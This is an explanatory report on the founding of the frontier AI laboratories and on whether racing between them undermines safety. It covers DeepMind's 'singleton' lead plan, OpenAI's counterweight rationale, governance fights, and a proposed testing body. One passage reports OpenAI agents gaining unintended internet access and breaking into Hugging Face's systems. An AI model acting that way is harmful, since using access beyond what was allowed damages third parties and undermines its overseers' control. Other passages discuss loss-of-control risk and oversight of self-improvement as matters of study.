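# Why the frontier AI laboratories were founded, and whether competition between them affects safety

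## The laboratories, their founders and the terms of the debate

Since 2010, a handful of companies have set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Several of their founders feared that a race to AGI would lead developers to hurry and take too little care, but their companies are now racing one another. The debate is about whether this competition has made AI more or less safe.

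The effect of competition on safety is hard to test, because doing so requires a comparison with a world nobody can observe, such as one in which OpenAI never existed and Google had fewer rivals. The stakes are also much higher than when the laboratories were small research groups. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers started in 2021 because they were worried about safety, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which comes to about $93.5 billion. The company warned buyers in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

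### Five laboratories

| Laboratory | Founded | Founders | Original legal form | Present owner | Present head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) | November 2010; sold to Google in 2014 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | British private company | Alphabet, Google's parent company | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president |
| OpenAI | December 2015 | Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and seven others | Nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors | Sam Altman, chief executive |
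| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others | Public benefit corporation | Public shareholders, founders and earlier investors | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence) | March 2023 | Elon Musk and eleven researchers | Public benefit corporation | SpaceX | Michael Nicolls, president |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross, Daniel Levy | Private corporation | Founders and investors, among them Nvidia, Alphabet and Sequoia | Ilya Sutskever, chief executive |

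A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which its directors must weigh alongside profit. OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019 and turned it into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A nonprofit foundation owns a minority of that corporation and appoints its board. xAI had dropped its public-benefit status by May 2024.

Two of the entries changed during 2026. On 5 August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis was giving up day-to-day management of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February and renamed it in October, though most of the debate still uses the old name. All eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the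 end of March.

Every laboratory in the table except DeepMind began as a reaction to an older one. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million, and OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Musk invested early in DeepMind before he helped start OpenAI. He left OpenAI in 2018, founded xAI in 2023, and sued OpenAI, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. A court dismissed the claim in May 2026 because he had filed it too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

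WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that the company was on a path to develop AI safely under Altman. Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, later broke with the company over similar concerns. He voted in November 2023 to remove Altman as chief executive and left in May 2024, after Altman had returned. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, Sutskever wanted to restrain the models and avoid developing them too quickly, while Altman wanted a profitable company.

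A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, so it must keep improving its models to remain one. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all released models that compete at this level. SSI's place at the frontier is unproven, but this report includes it because of the argument on which Sutskever founded it. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) put SSI's value at about $32 billion when, after two years, it had no product on the market and had given no public demonstration. Globes has since reported one investor's claim that SSI's first model was days away, without any comment from Sutskever. Other companies also compete, including Meta, which tried to buy SSI in 2025 and hired Gross away from it when Sutskever refused.

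### AGI, alignment, race and lead

The laboratories define AGI differently, and the definition has at times had financial consequences. Under a 2025 agreement, OpenAI was to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The two companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026. Nolan reported that Hassabis told his staff in August 2026 that he believed AGI was close. Such a claim is hard to check unless the speaker specifies which intellectual work the system must do and whether it must match an average person or an expert.

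Superintelligence usually means an AI system more capable than any human being, a step beyond AGI, and SSI set out to build it. In October 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general, which is how xAI got its new name. The word may therefore refer to quite different systems in an older text and in a recent American government document.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as people intend and to respect human values, including in situations its developers did not foresee. Safety is a wider term that also covers preventing people from using an obedient system to do harm, and keeping control of a system whose alignment has failed.

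A race is a contest in which each laboratory gains from arriving earlier than its rivals. Companies can compete without racing. Two bakeries on the same street compete every day, but neither gains much from baking the first loaf. In AI, the prize for being early might be customers, investment or the best researchers. It might be much larger if the first company to build AGI could use it to stay ahead permanently. The size of the prize matters to the argument because a contest for permanent control puts far more pressure on a company than a contest for next year's customers.

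The companies clearly compete hard. Anthropic released its model Claude in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and WGCU describes the two companies as neck and neck ever since. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, to speed up its work in response to ChatGPT. The companies also compete for staff. According to Nolan, Google has lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. They compete for investment too. In October 2026 two people told Reuters that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments from investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale, The Paypers reported.

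The lead is the time or capability by which one laboratory is ahead of the next. A three-month lead may mean only a slightly better model when progress is slow, but could mean a much more capable one when progress is fast. Outsiders have trouble measuring a lead because they see only what a company has released. In August 2026, for example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, while Hassabis was praising the progress of Gemini 4, which the public had not yet seen.

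A lead matters for safety because a laboratory can use the time to test its models. Suppose a company wants to test a new model for three months before release, and its rival does not also stop to test. If the company starts with a one-year lead, it will still be nine months ahead when it finishes, but if it starts with a one-month lead, it will be two months behind.

### Safety effort and safety outcome

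Much of the disagreement about racing is easier to follow if safety effort is distinguished from safety outcome. Safety effort is the staff, computing power, money, testing time and delay that a laboratory puts into safety. Safety outcome is the resulting harm or loss of control that happens or that people avoid.

A laboratory that holds back a finished model for two months so that testers can look for dangerous abilities has put effort into safety. A delay counts as safety effort only if safety is its purpose. Nolan reported the late arrival of Gemini 3.5 Pro as one of Google's difficulties, alongside the loss of senior staff, and lateness alone is not evidence of caution. An example of a bad safety outcome occurred in mid-2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, gained internet access that the company had not intended them to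 have. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

It is tempting to assume that more effort brings a better outcome. Other things being equal it probably does, but other things are rarely equal when the models themselves keep changing. Imagine a model with 20 dangerous faults and a team of ten testers who find 15 of them, so that five get through. The next model is more capable and has 100 faults. The laboratory triples its team to thirty, and the testers now find 85. Effort has tripled and the share of faults found has risen from 75% to 85%, yet 15 faults get through where five did before. (The figures are invented, and real faults do not come in countable units, but the arithmetic holds for any case in which danger grows faster than the ability to catch it.)

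Safety work can also address the wrong problem. Teaching a chatbot to refuse offensive requests, for example, would do little to stop an agent from breaking out of a test environment. Successful safety work may also speed up development. If it makes a model reliable enough to sell, the company earns more and can afford to build the next model sooner. Whether that is a net gain depends on how dangerous the next model is.

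The risk to the public depends on what all the laboratories do. A company that tests a model for an extra three months does little to protect the public if a less careful rival releases one with the same dangerous ability in the meantime. A discovery that one laboratory publishes may also make the others' models safer without their having to pay for the research. And a company can put very little effort into safety and still avoid a disaster, through luck or because its models were not yet capable of causing one.

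The distinction also affects what researchers can measure. They can count safety staff or weeks of testing when companies disclose them, but the catastrophes that the founders feared most have not happened. Evidence about racing is therefore mostly about safety effort, and using it to draw conclusions about outcomes requires a further argument.

### Five positions and three disputes

DeepMind was founded on the idea that one careful laboratory should get far enough ahead to take its time over the last and most dangerous steps. OpenAI's founders, and Musk again with xAI, wanted a counterweight so that no other company would control AGI alone. Anthropic and SSI were founded on the view that if others are going to build very powerful AI anyway, people who put safety first should be among those building it. Defenders of competition think that rivalry protects the public, because customers can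 leave a company that behaves badly and no single company can dictate terms to everyone else. Critics of the whole enterprise say that racing is the danger, because every additional competitor gives the others a reason to hurry.

A person can hold more than one of these views at once. Someone may believe that racing is dangerous and still join a frontier laboratory because they think the race will continue regardless. The strength of that reason depends largely on whether the race would have continued without the people who joined, and how fast.

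People who hold these views disagree on three points of fact. One is whether racing reduces safety work. When a rival is close, each week of testing puts a company at greater risk of falling behind, but the company may also have commercial reasons to be careful, if its customers will pay for reliability or if one bad accident could ruin it. The stronger pressure may well be different for an everyday software fault, which customers notice, than for a rare catastrophe, which they cannot judge in advance.

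Another question is whether rivals can slow down together. A laboratory that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. If all of them slow down by the same amount, they keep their relative positions and gain time for safety work, but each company then needs a way to know that the others have kept their word and that no newcomer will use the slowdown to catch up.

The last question is whether more laboratories spread control over AI or concentrate it. Five laboratories seem to protect against a single controller better than one does, if they are independent of each other. But the table lists Alphabet as both the owner of DeepMind and an investor in SSI.

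## DeepMind's founding case for one careful laboratory in the lead

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. They planned to solve intelligence, by which they meant building AGI, and then use it to solve everything else, above all problems in science and medicine. Sixteen years later, Hassabis said in an interview that the plan's broad arc had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

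His best evidence is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of building blocks. Biologists had worked on the problem for fifty years. DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins and gave the results away, which helps researchers study diseases and look for drugs.

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video-game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, came to AGI as a scientist. In a published conversation with Manyika, he said that nothing thrilled him more than discovering something for the first time. Legg had thought about the danger as well as the science. He wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), on theoretical models of extremely capable machines. In a 2011 interview on the online forum LessWrong, he discussed the risk of human extinction from AI, and he later led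 DeepMind's safety work.

Few people in industry took AGI seriously in 2010. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay by a member of a Chinese AI laboratory who drew on a biography of Hassabis, describes those who did as near-freaks. A founder could therefore expect few rivals, and Hassabis's idea of how to build AGI safely depended on that.

### How a lead could pay for safety

Much of the public evidence about Hassabis's early thinking comes from *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography. Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book is a good guide to what Hassabis says he intended. It is weaker evidence of what he would have done with a large lead, because he never had to make that decision.

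In a passage quoted in a *Book review* on LessWrong, Mallaby writes that Hassabis assumed a "singleton", a single project without serious rivals, offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists together in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. Part of the inspiration was the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. According to Huxiu, Hassabis used the same comparison when raising money from Musk, with himself as the modern Oppenheimer.

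The safety argument is that a laboratory led by scientists would get well ahead of everyone else. When it came close to AGI, it would stop pushing for more capability, bring in outside experts and work on making the system safe. Its rivals would keep going, but they would be so far behind that the laboratory could finish this work before any of them reached AGI, so the first AGI would be safe.

The pause comes late because some safety problems may only show up in systems that are nearly AGI. If researchers could solve every safety problem on weaker systems, they could do so years in advance and would not need a lead at the end. The laboratory must also recognise when it is close enough to AGI to pause, which is difficult when experts disagree about what AGI is.

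A lead can shrink while a laboratory is using it. Suppose a laboratory is 24 months ahead and needs 18 months for safety work. If its rivals carry on at the same pace, it finishes with six months to spare. But suppose they learn how the leader did it, from published papers or from staff they hire away, and this halves the time they need. They now arrive after 12 months, when a third of the safety work is still undone. (These are invented figures.)

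Taking the lead also has a downside, because a laboratory that does so by moving faster brings AGI closer, both for itself and for anyone who learns from its work. The downside is small if others were about to build AGI anyway, but it may have been large in 2010, when hardly anyone was trying.

Even someone who accepts this reasoning must also believe that DeepMind had a large lead, that careful people controlled the company, and that they would have been willing to give up that lead to work on safety.

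### A joint project instead of one company

Hassabis has also proposed ways to get a careful final stage without relying on one company's lead. He has called for an international research project modelled on CERN, the laboratory near Geneva where many countries share the cost and results of particle physics. He also wanted an inspection body, like the agency that inspects nuclear programmes, to watch for dangerous AI projects elsewhere.

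The two proposals depend on each other. A joint project could move slowly if all the leading researchers worked on it, because nobody outside would be close behind. But any country or company that stayed out could use the delay to catch up, so somebody would have to inspect the outsiders. The inspectors would need the power to stop a project they thought unsafe, and governments would have to give them that power.

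The CERN-like project that Hassabis dreamed of does not exist. The Wire's review of Mallaby's book lists it among failed attempts to govern AI, along with OpenAI's nonprofit board and an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work. The plan Hassabis published in 2026 is more modest and leaves the companies separate.

### How far ahead DeepMind was

DeepMind was losing contests for researchers even before Google bought it. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, auctioned a small company he had formed with his students, including Sutskever. Huxiu reports that DeepMind bid everything it had, $10 million, and that Google won with $44 million. Hassabis later tried to recruit Sutskever and failed.

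DeepMind's clearest lead was in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards for success. Its program AlphaGo used this method to beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one in March 2016. The lead would matter only if reinforcement learning turned out to be the way to AGI, and OpenAI was putting its effort into language models, which learn from large amounts of text.

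Those models relied on the transformer, a design that Google's researchers had invented. According to the *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated around 2019 how much language models would improve with size, and it fell behind. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". They were scientists who looked down on engineering, and in this case the engineers were right. This complicates the founding argument, because the scientific outlook that made DeepMind seem a good choice of leader also helped make it fall behind.

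OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google hurried out a rival called Bard, whose poor debut wiped more than $100 billion off the company's market value, Huxiu reports. Google then merged DeepMind with Google Brain, and Hassabis took charge of the combined laboratory. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that Google should have had a years-long head start. Google recovered enough that some people worried it was pulling away, and then it fell behind again.

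In the most recent swing in DeepMind's standing, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory and that its chances were back to zero. By November, new Gemini models had returned Google to the top of the industry's rankings. Stephen Morris, a journalist who covered the recovery, reports that Gemini researchers had hung SemiAnalysis's verdict at their desks as motivation and now wanted the firm to retract it.

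Google could have taken the kind of pause Hassabis had imagined only if its unreleased models were a year or more ahead of its competitors' models, and its record since 2022 gives little reason to think they were.

### Who controlled DeepMind

The founders began giving up control almost at once, because AGI research was expensive. The investor Peter Thiel put in $2.3 million for nearly half the company, Huxiu reports, and Musk later invested $5 million. In 2013 DeepMind raised another $25 million, including $13.6 million from Solina Chau, who represented the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. By then Thiel was reluctant to invest more. He had liked DeepMind partly because the idea was unpopular, but AI was becoming fashionable.

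Hassabis was tired of asking for money. Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis* quotes a passage from the biography in which he recalled thinking about Google, "I'll get a shitload of computers and then I'll solve intelligence." Facebook offered more than Google did. The *Book review* says Hassabis turned Facebook down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. He also rejected a bid from Musk, whose ability to pay for enough computing power looked doubtful.

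Under the 2014 sale DeepMind got Google's computing power and the right to run itself, according to Huxiu, and Google's main condition was that Hassabis stay. Accounts differ on whether Google or Musk promised DeepMind more autonomy. Either way, the right to run a laboratory from day to day is not the same as owning it. If Google's management and DeepMind's founders ever disagreed about whether to release a powerful system, the owner would be in the stronger position. (The scientists of the Manhattan Project were in a similar position. They built the bomb, and the American government decided how to use it.)

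DeepMind's leaders looked for a check on that power. Suleyman pushed hardest for Google to accept an ethics and safety board. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX. They listened to DeepMind's plans and then backed OpenAI, and Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt they had double-crossed him. Musk feared that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship" and saw a rival laboratory as the better check.

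So a meeting about safety may have helped create the competitor that ended DeepMind's hopes of working alone. This points to a weakness in any plan to keep one laboratory in the lead. People outside the laboratory have to trust whoever runs it, and those who don't have a reason to start a rival. The further ahead the laboratory gets, the more outsiders stand to lose if that trust is misplaced.

It is unclear whether DeepMind could have stayed independent. The *Book review* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money for this work as independent companies, though with difficulty. Their success does not prove that DeepMind could have raised as much in 2014, because investors had seen much more of what AI could do by the time OpenAI and Anthropic needed their largest sums.

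The review describes tension after the sale, around 2017, between Hassabis and Pichai, who seemed to take a shorter-term view of AI's potential than Google's founders did. The 2023 merger gave Hassabis authority over far more of Google's AI research, but by then Google needed him to catch up with OpenAI.

Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the laboratory in August 2026, but he does not have Hassabis's old title of chief executive. Huxiu expects Google to absorb DeepMind fully. Nolan says Hassabis's new role focuses on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI, and Hassabis told staff that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity. He may still have a good deal of influence, but Kavukcuoglu acknowledged to Morris that Hassabis's priorities had shifted away from research on the leading language models, which a pause would have to cover.

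Kavukcuoglu is a computer scientist who joined DeepMind in 2012, before the sale, so the change did not simply replace scientists with businessmen. But his authority and budget come from Google's management. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in the same reshuffle to start a public benefit corporation. Nolan reports that Dean said a team outside a public company has room to make decisions that are not purely in the company's financial interest. A long pause for safety would be one such decision.

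### From a private pause to a standards body

Before ChatGPT, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models. The *Book review* says OpenAI rushed ChatGPT's release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby concludes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once ChatGPT became popular with consumers. Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime." A laboratory that sees competition this way is unlikely to give up months of progress voluntarily.

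Google once had a lead, in the years when it had the transformer and its rivals had no popular product. It lost that lead largely because it misjudged language models, so the episode does not show whether its leaders would have given up an advantage for safety.

By July 2026 Hassabis was no longer relying on a single laboratory to provide the pause. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". Hindustan Times' *‘Future is not yet written’* reports that he also described an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" in which progress was outpacing understanding. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) quotes his complaint that people were not giving themselves "the time and space" to get the technology right; the lead was meant to provide both.

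Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, a private, industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street firms under a federal regulator's oversight. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the plan. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for a tendency to deceive. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

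Independent members would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The rules would cover every model above a certain level of capability, whatever its country of origin. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, would also oversee the new body. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year.

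Rivals including Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan in public, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Their support makes sense, since the rule would delay every company equally. But praising a proposal is easy, and the companies would only have to make a real sacrifice once the body told them to hold back a finished model.

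Companies outside the United States have less reason to cooperate. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that Hassabis offers them only one motive, access to the American market, and that China has instead called for a global organisation open to all countries. A Chinese developer that sells little in America could ignore the tests.

The plan also gives much less time than the one Hassabis started with. Thirty days may be enough to find out that a model helps people build weapons, but not to solve an open problem in alignment. Tests before release also come too late to prevent harm from a company's internal use of a model. That gap matters more as companies use AI systems to build better AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Business Today's *‘We're entering a new age’* quotes Hassabis's warning that people will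 need "robust safeguards" to keep control of such systems. The power to coordinate a slowdown could fill the gap if the body learned of the danger in time and the laboratories complied.

Four months later Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero". He described reaching AGI first as DeepMind's constant goal, according to Morris, and attributed the recent jump in Gemini's abilities to self-improvement.

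His statement does not contradict the founding argument outright. Hassabis also wanted to be first, because a laboratory that is behind has no lead to give up. Hassabis was proposing a policy for the whole industry, while Kavukcuoglu was describing his company's strategy after a difficult year. Google could try to win under today's rules and still support stricter ones, and Pichai endorsed the July plan. But the founding argument included a promise to stop near the end, whereas "priority zero" puts staying in front above everything else.

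Kavukcuoglu said that Google would keep human oversight of AI self-improvement because of the risk of losing control. That is a real commitment, but how much it protects anyone depends on what the oversight involves. The term could describe a person who has a week to study a training run and can stop it, but also one who nominally approves a hundred changes a day that the AI system has already made.

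Google can also argue that a large company can pay for safety work. Alphabet expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, and its other businesses would still bring in money if a model were late. A start-up that has to impress investors every few months may not survive a long delay. But the $205 billion mostly measures how much Google is investing in AI, and is weak evidence of how much of its computing power goes to safety research.

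Google is also less insulated from competition than its size suggests. Morris reports fears that AI will reduce the company's profits from search without replacing the lost revenue, and executives hope that the new Gemini models will win users back. In October, Alphabet's market value fell by half a trillion dollars in a single day as investors reacted to its spending plans. Google can afford a pause more easily than a start-up can, but it could lose a very profitable business if a rival's AI replaced its search engine during that pause.

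## OpenAI and xAI as counterweights to a single controller

In May 2015, sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, who then ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, asked whether it should start a Manhattan Project for AI, the same comparison Hassabis used for his own plan. The email later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it.

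Altman did not explain what was wrong with Google or why a different company would be safer. Any company with the only AGI would also be a single controller.

In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because he thought the safest future was one in which many people held that power. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear what that required, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Altman wanted to spread the power of AI among individuals, but his plan would first have put it in the hands of five people from the technology industry.

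Musk had a more personal reason to distrust Google. He had been close friends with Larry Page, its co-founder, and has said that OpenAI exists because Page did not take AI safety seriously enough. The New York Times later described an argument between them at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page imagined people merging with intelligent machines, and many kinds of intelligence competing for resources until the best won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life, and Musk later described the insult as the last straw.

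Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013, but the Times dates it later. If the Times is right, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan before the party, so the quarrel cannot have given him the idea. Page's opinions about the distant future are also weak evidence of how Google would have handled a dangerous system, because Hassabis was running DeepMind.

### What the founders promised in 2015

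OpenAI's founders announced the organization on 11 December 2015, writing that human-level AI could greatly benefit or greatly damage society (OpenAI, 2015). When such AI came within reach, they wrote, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. They made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn a return for shareholders. They said it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

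OpenAI's founders also wanted AI to be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied this wording from the press release the day it came out, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day. The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", without "safely". This may be a careless edit, but the missing word limited how widely the founders meant to spread the technology.

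Spreading AI widely is not obviously safer than leaving it with a few careful people, and OpenAI's founders did not argue the point in their announcement. Brockman gave a reason in March 2016, in draft answers to a magazine's fact-checker that he sent to Musk for approval. He wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check, but added that OpenAI did not claim to have all the answers. A month later, Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI.

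If ten groups have AI systems of similar strength and one uses its system to break into banks, the other nine can use theirs to find and repair the weak points. The argument is weaker if attacking is much easier than defending, as it may be with biological weapons, where a defender may need months to make a vaccine. It also fails if one group gets so far ahead that the others' systems cannot counter its own.

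Brockman's argument is about people who use AI to do harm. Having several laboratories offers much less protection against an AI system that its own developers cannot control. Ten laboratories that have each lost control of a system are no safer than one that has, and the more laboratories there are, the greater the chance that at least one makes a serious mistake.

### "One mind to rule the world"

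OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for staff before OpenAI had announced itself. On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000.

Pay was still a problem in February 2016, when Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's standard offer was $175,000 a year plus a $125,000 bonus, while one researcher it wanted was getting $765,000 in salary and stock at Google. Musk told him to go higher. In the same email, quoted in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024), Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that if it won, that would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

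When the emails came out in 2024, Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher at DeepMind who had reported directly to Hassabis, called most of their claims about DeepMind "absolute rubbish". He wrote that he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to figure out intelligence and how to do good with it. They had opened their laboratories to Musk and the others, who "abused our openness". De Freitas also objected to billionaires deciding such matters at all, and wanted the public to decide.

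De Freitas was well placed to know what DeepMind's researchers thought, but he was also defending his old laboratory, and by 2024 he worked for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner. Hassabis's early hope for a project without serious rivals partly supports Musk's view, but wanting to finish first to allow time for safety work is different from wanting to rule the world. Even if Hassabis's motives were good, Musk's worry still has some force because Google owned DeepMind.

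Musk had also overestimated how close DeepMind was. A few days before he wrote about his stress, he told Sutskever that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. Overestimating them is more dangerous in a race to AGI than in running a car company, where it may be good advice. If every laboratory overestimates its rivals, all of them will hurry more than they need to.

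### How the argument turned on its authors

OpenAI soon found that it needed far more computing power than its founders had expected. In 2017 it was training an AI system to play the video game Dota 2, and the experiments kept growing. In December 2024, while Musk was suing the company, OpenAI published emails from that period (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI selected emails that support its side of the case, but much of what they contain is unflattering to the company.

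In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, though it would have to increase its spending exponentially every year. His list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI included to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wrote that exclusive access to a new kind of chip could put OpenAI far ahead of the competition.

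This was hard to reconcile with Brockman's picture of many agents with similar capabilities. An overwhelming advantage would have made OpenAI the leader that others had to trust, much as Hassabis had planned for DeepMind. Sutskever may have thought that OpenAI deserved that trust because it was a nonprofit. But by then he, Brockman and Musk were already discussing whether to form a for-profit company.

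Their negotiations in September centred on who would control it. Musk wanted to own more than half the shares and be chief executive. He told Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. Under his proposal, the first investors would appoint four directors, and Musk would hold most of those investors' shares. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. The board would then grow to 12 or perhaps 16. At 16, Musk's four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

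The dilution was not certain, because Musk also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore have blocked a newcomer, and with four of the first seven seats, Musk's side could have kept its majority indefinitely. He may not have intended to, since he wrote that boards of good, smart people almost never come down to a single vote.

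Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting. Then, on 20 September, they wrote to Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him why they had started OpenAI. Musk was afraid that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", they wrote, and so were they, so it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. (Tom's Hardware attributes the phrase to Musk himself, but it comes from their email.)

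Musk had argued that Sutskever and Brockman's greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter more than any individual. A small research group may collapse if its chief scientist leaves, but a company a few months from AGI can probably finish without him. OpenAI's later history supports them, since the company carried on after Musk left in 2018 and after Sutskever left in 2024.

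In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also told Musk that Altman had been a "genuine counterbalance" to him. So they were relying on the two men to restrain each other, and that protection would end if either left.

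Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

### Why OpenAI took investors' money

The nonprofit could not raise enough from donors. In 2015 the founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, though they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk had suggested the $1 billion figure because he thought the $100 million Altman and Brockman had planned to raise would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI (2024) reported that the nonprofit had actually received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

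In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to merge it into Tesla, his car company, and forwarded an email suggesting that Tesla could serve as its "cash cow". He wrote that even with Tesla's support, the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small, but "it just isn't zero". Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to working through Tesla, because it had a duty to maximise returns for its shareholders. Musk resigned as OpenAI's co-chair in February.

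That December, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years and was working on a deal to move its computing from Google to Microsoft. OpenAI's founders had started it as an alternative to Google, but it had been renting Google's computers. Musk answered on 26 December that the chance of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources is 0%". He wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

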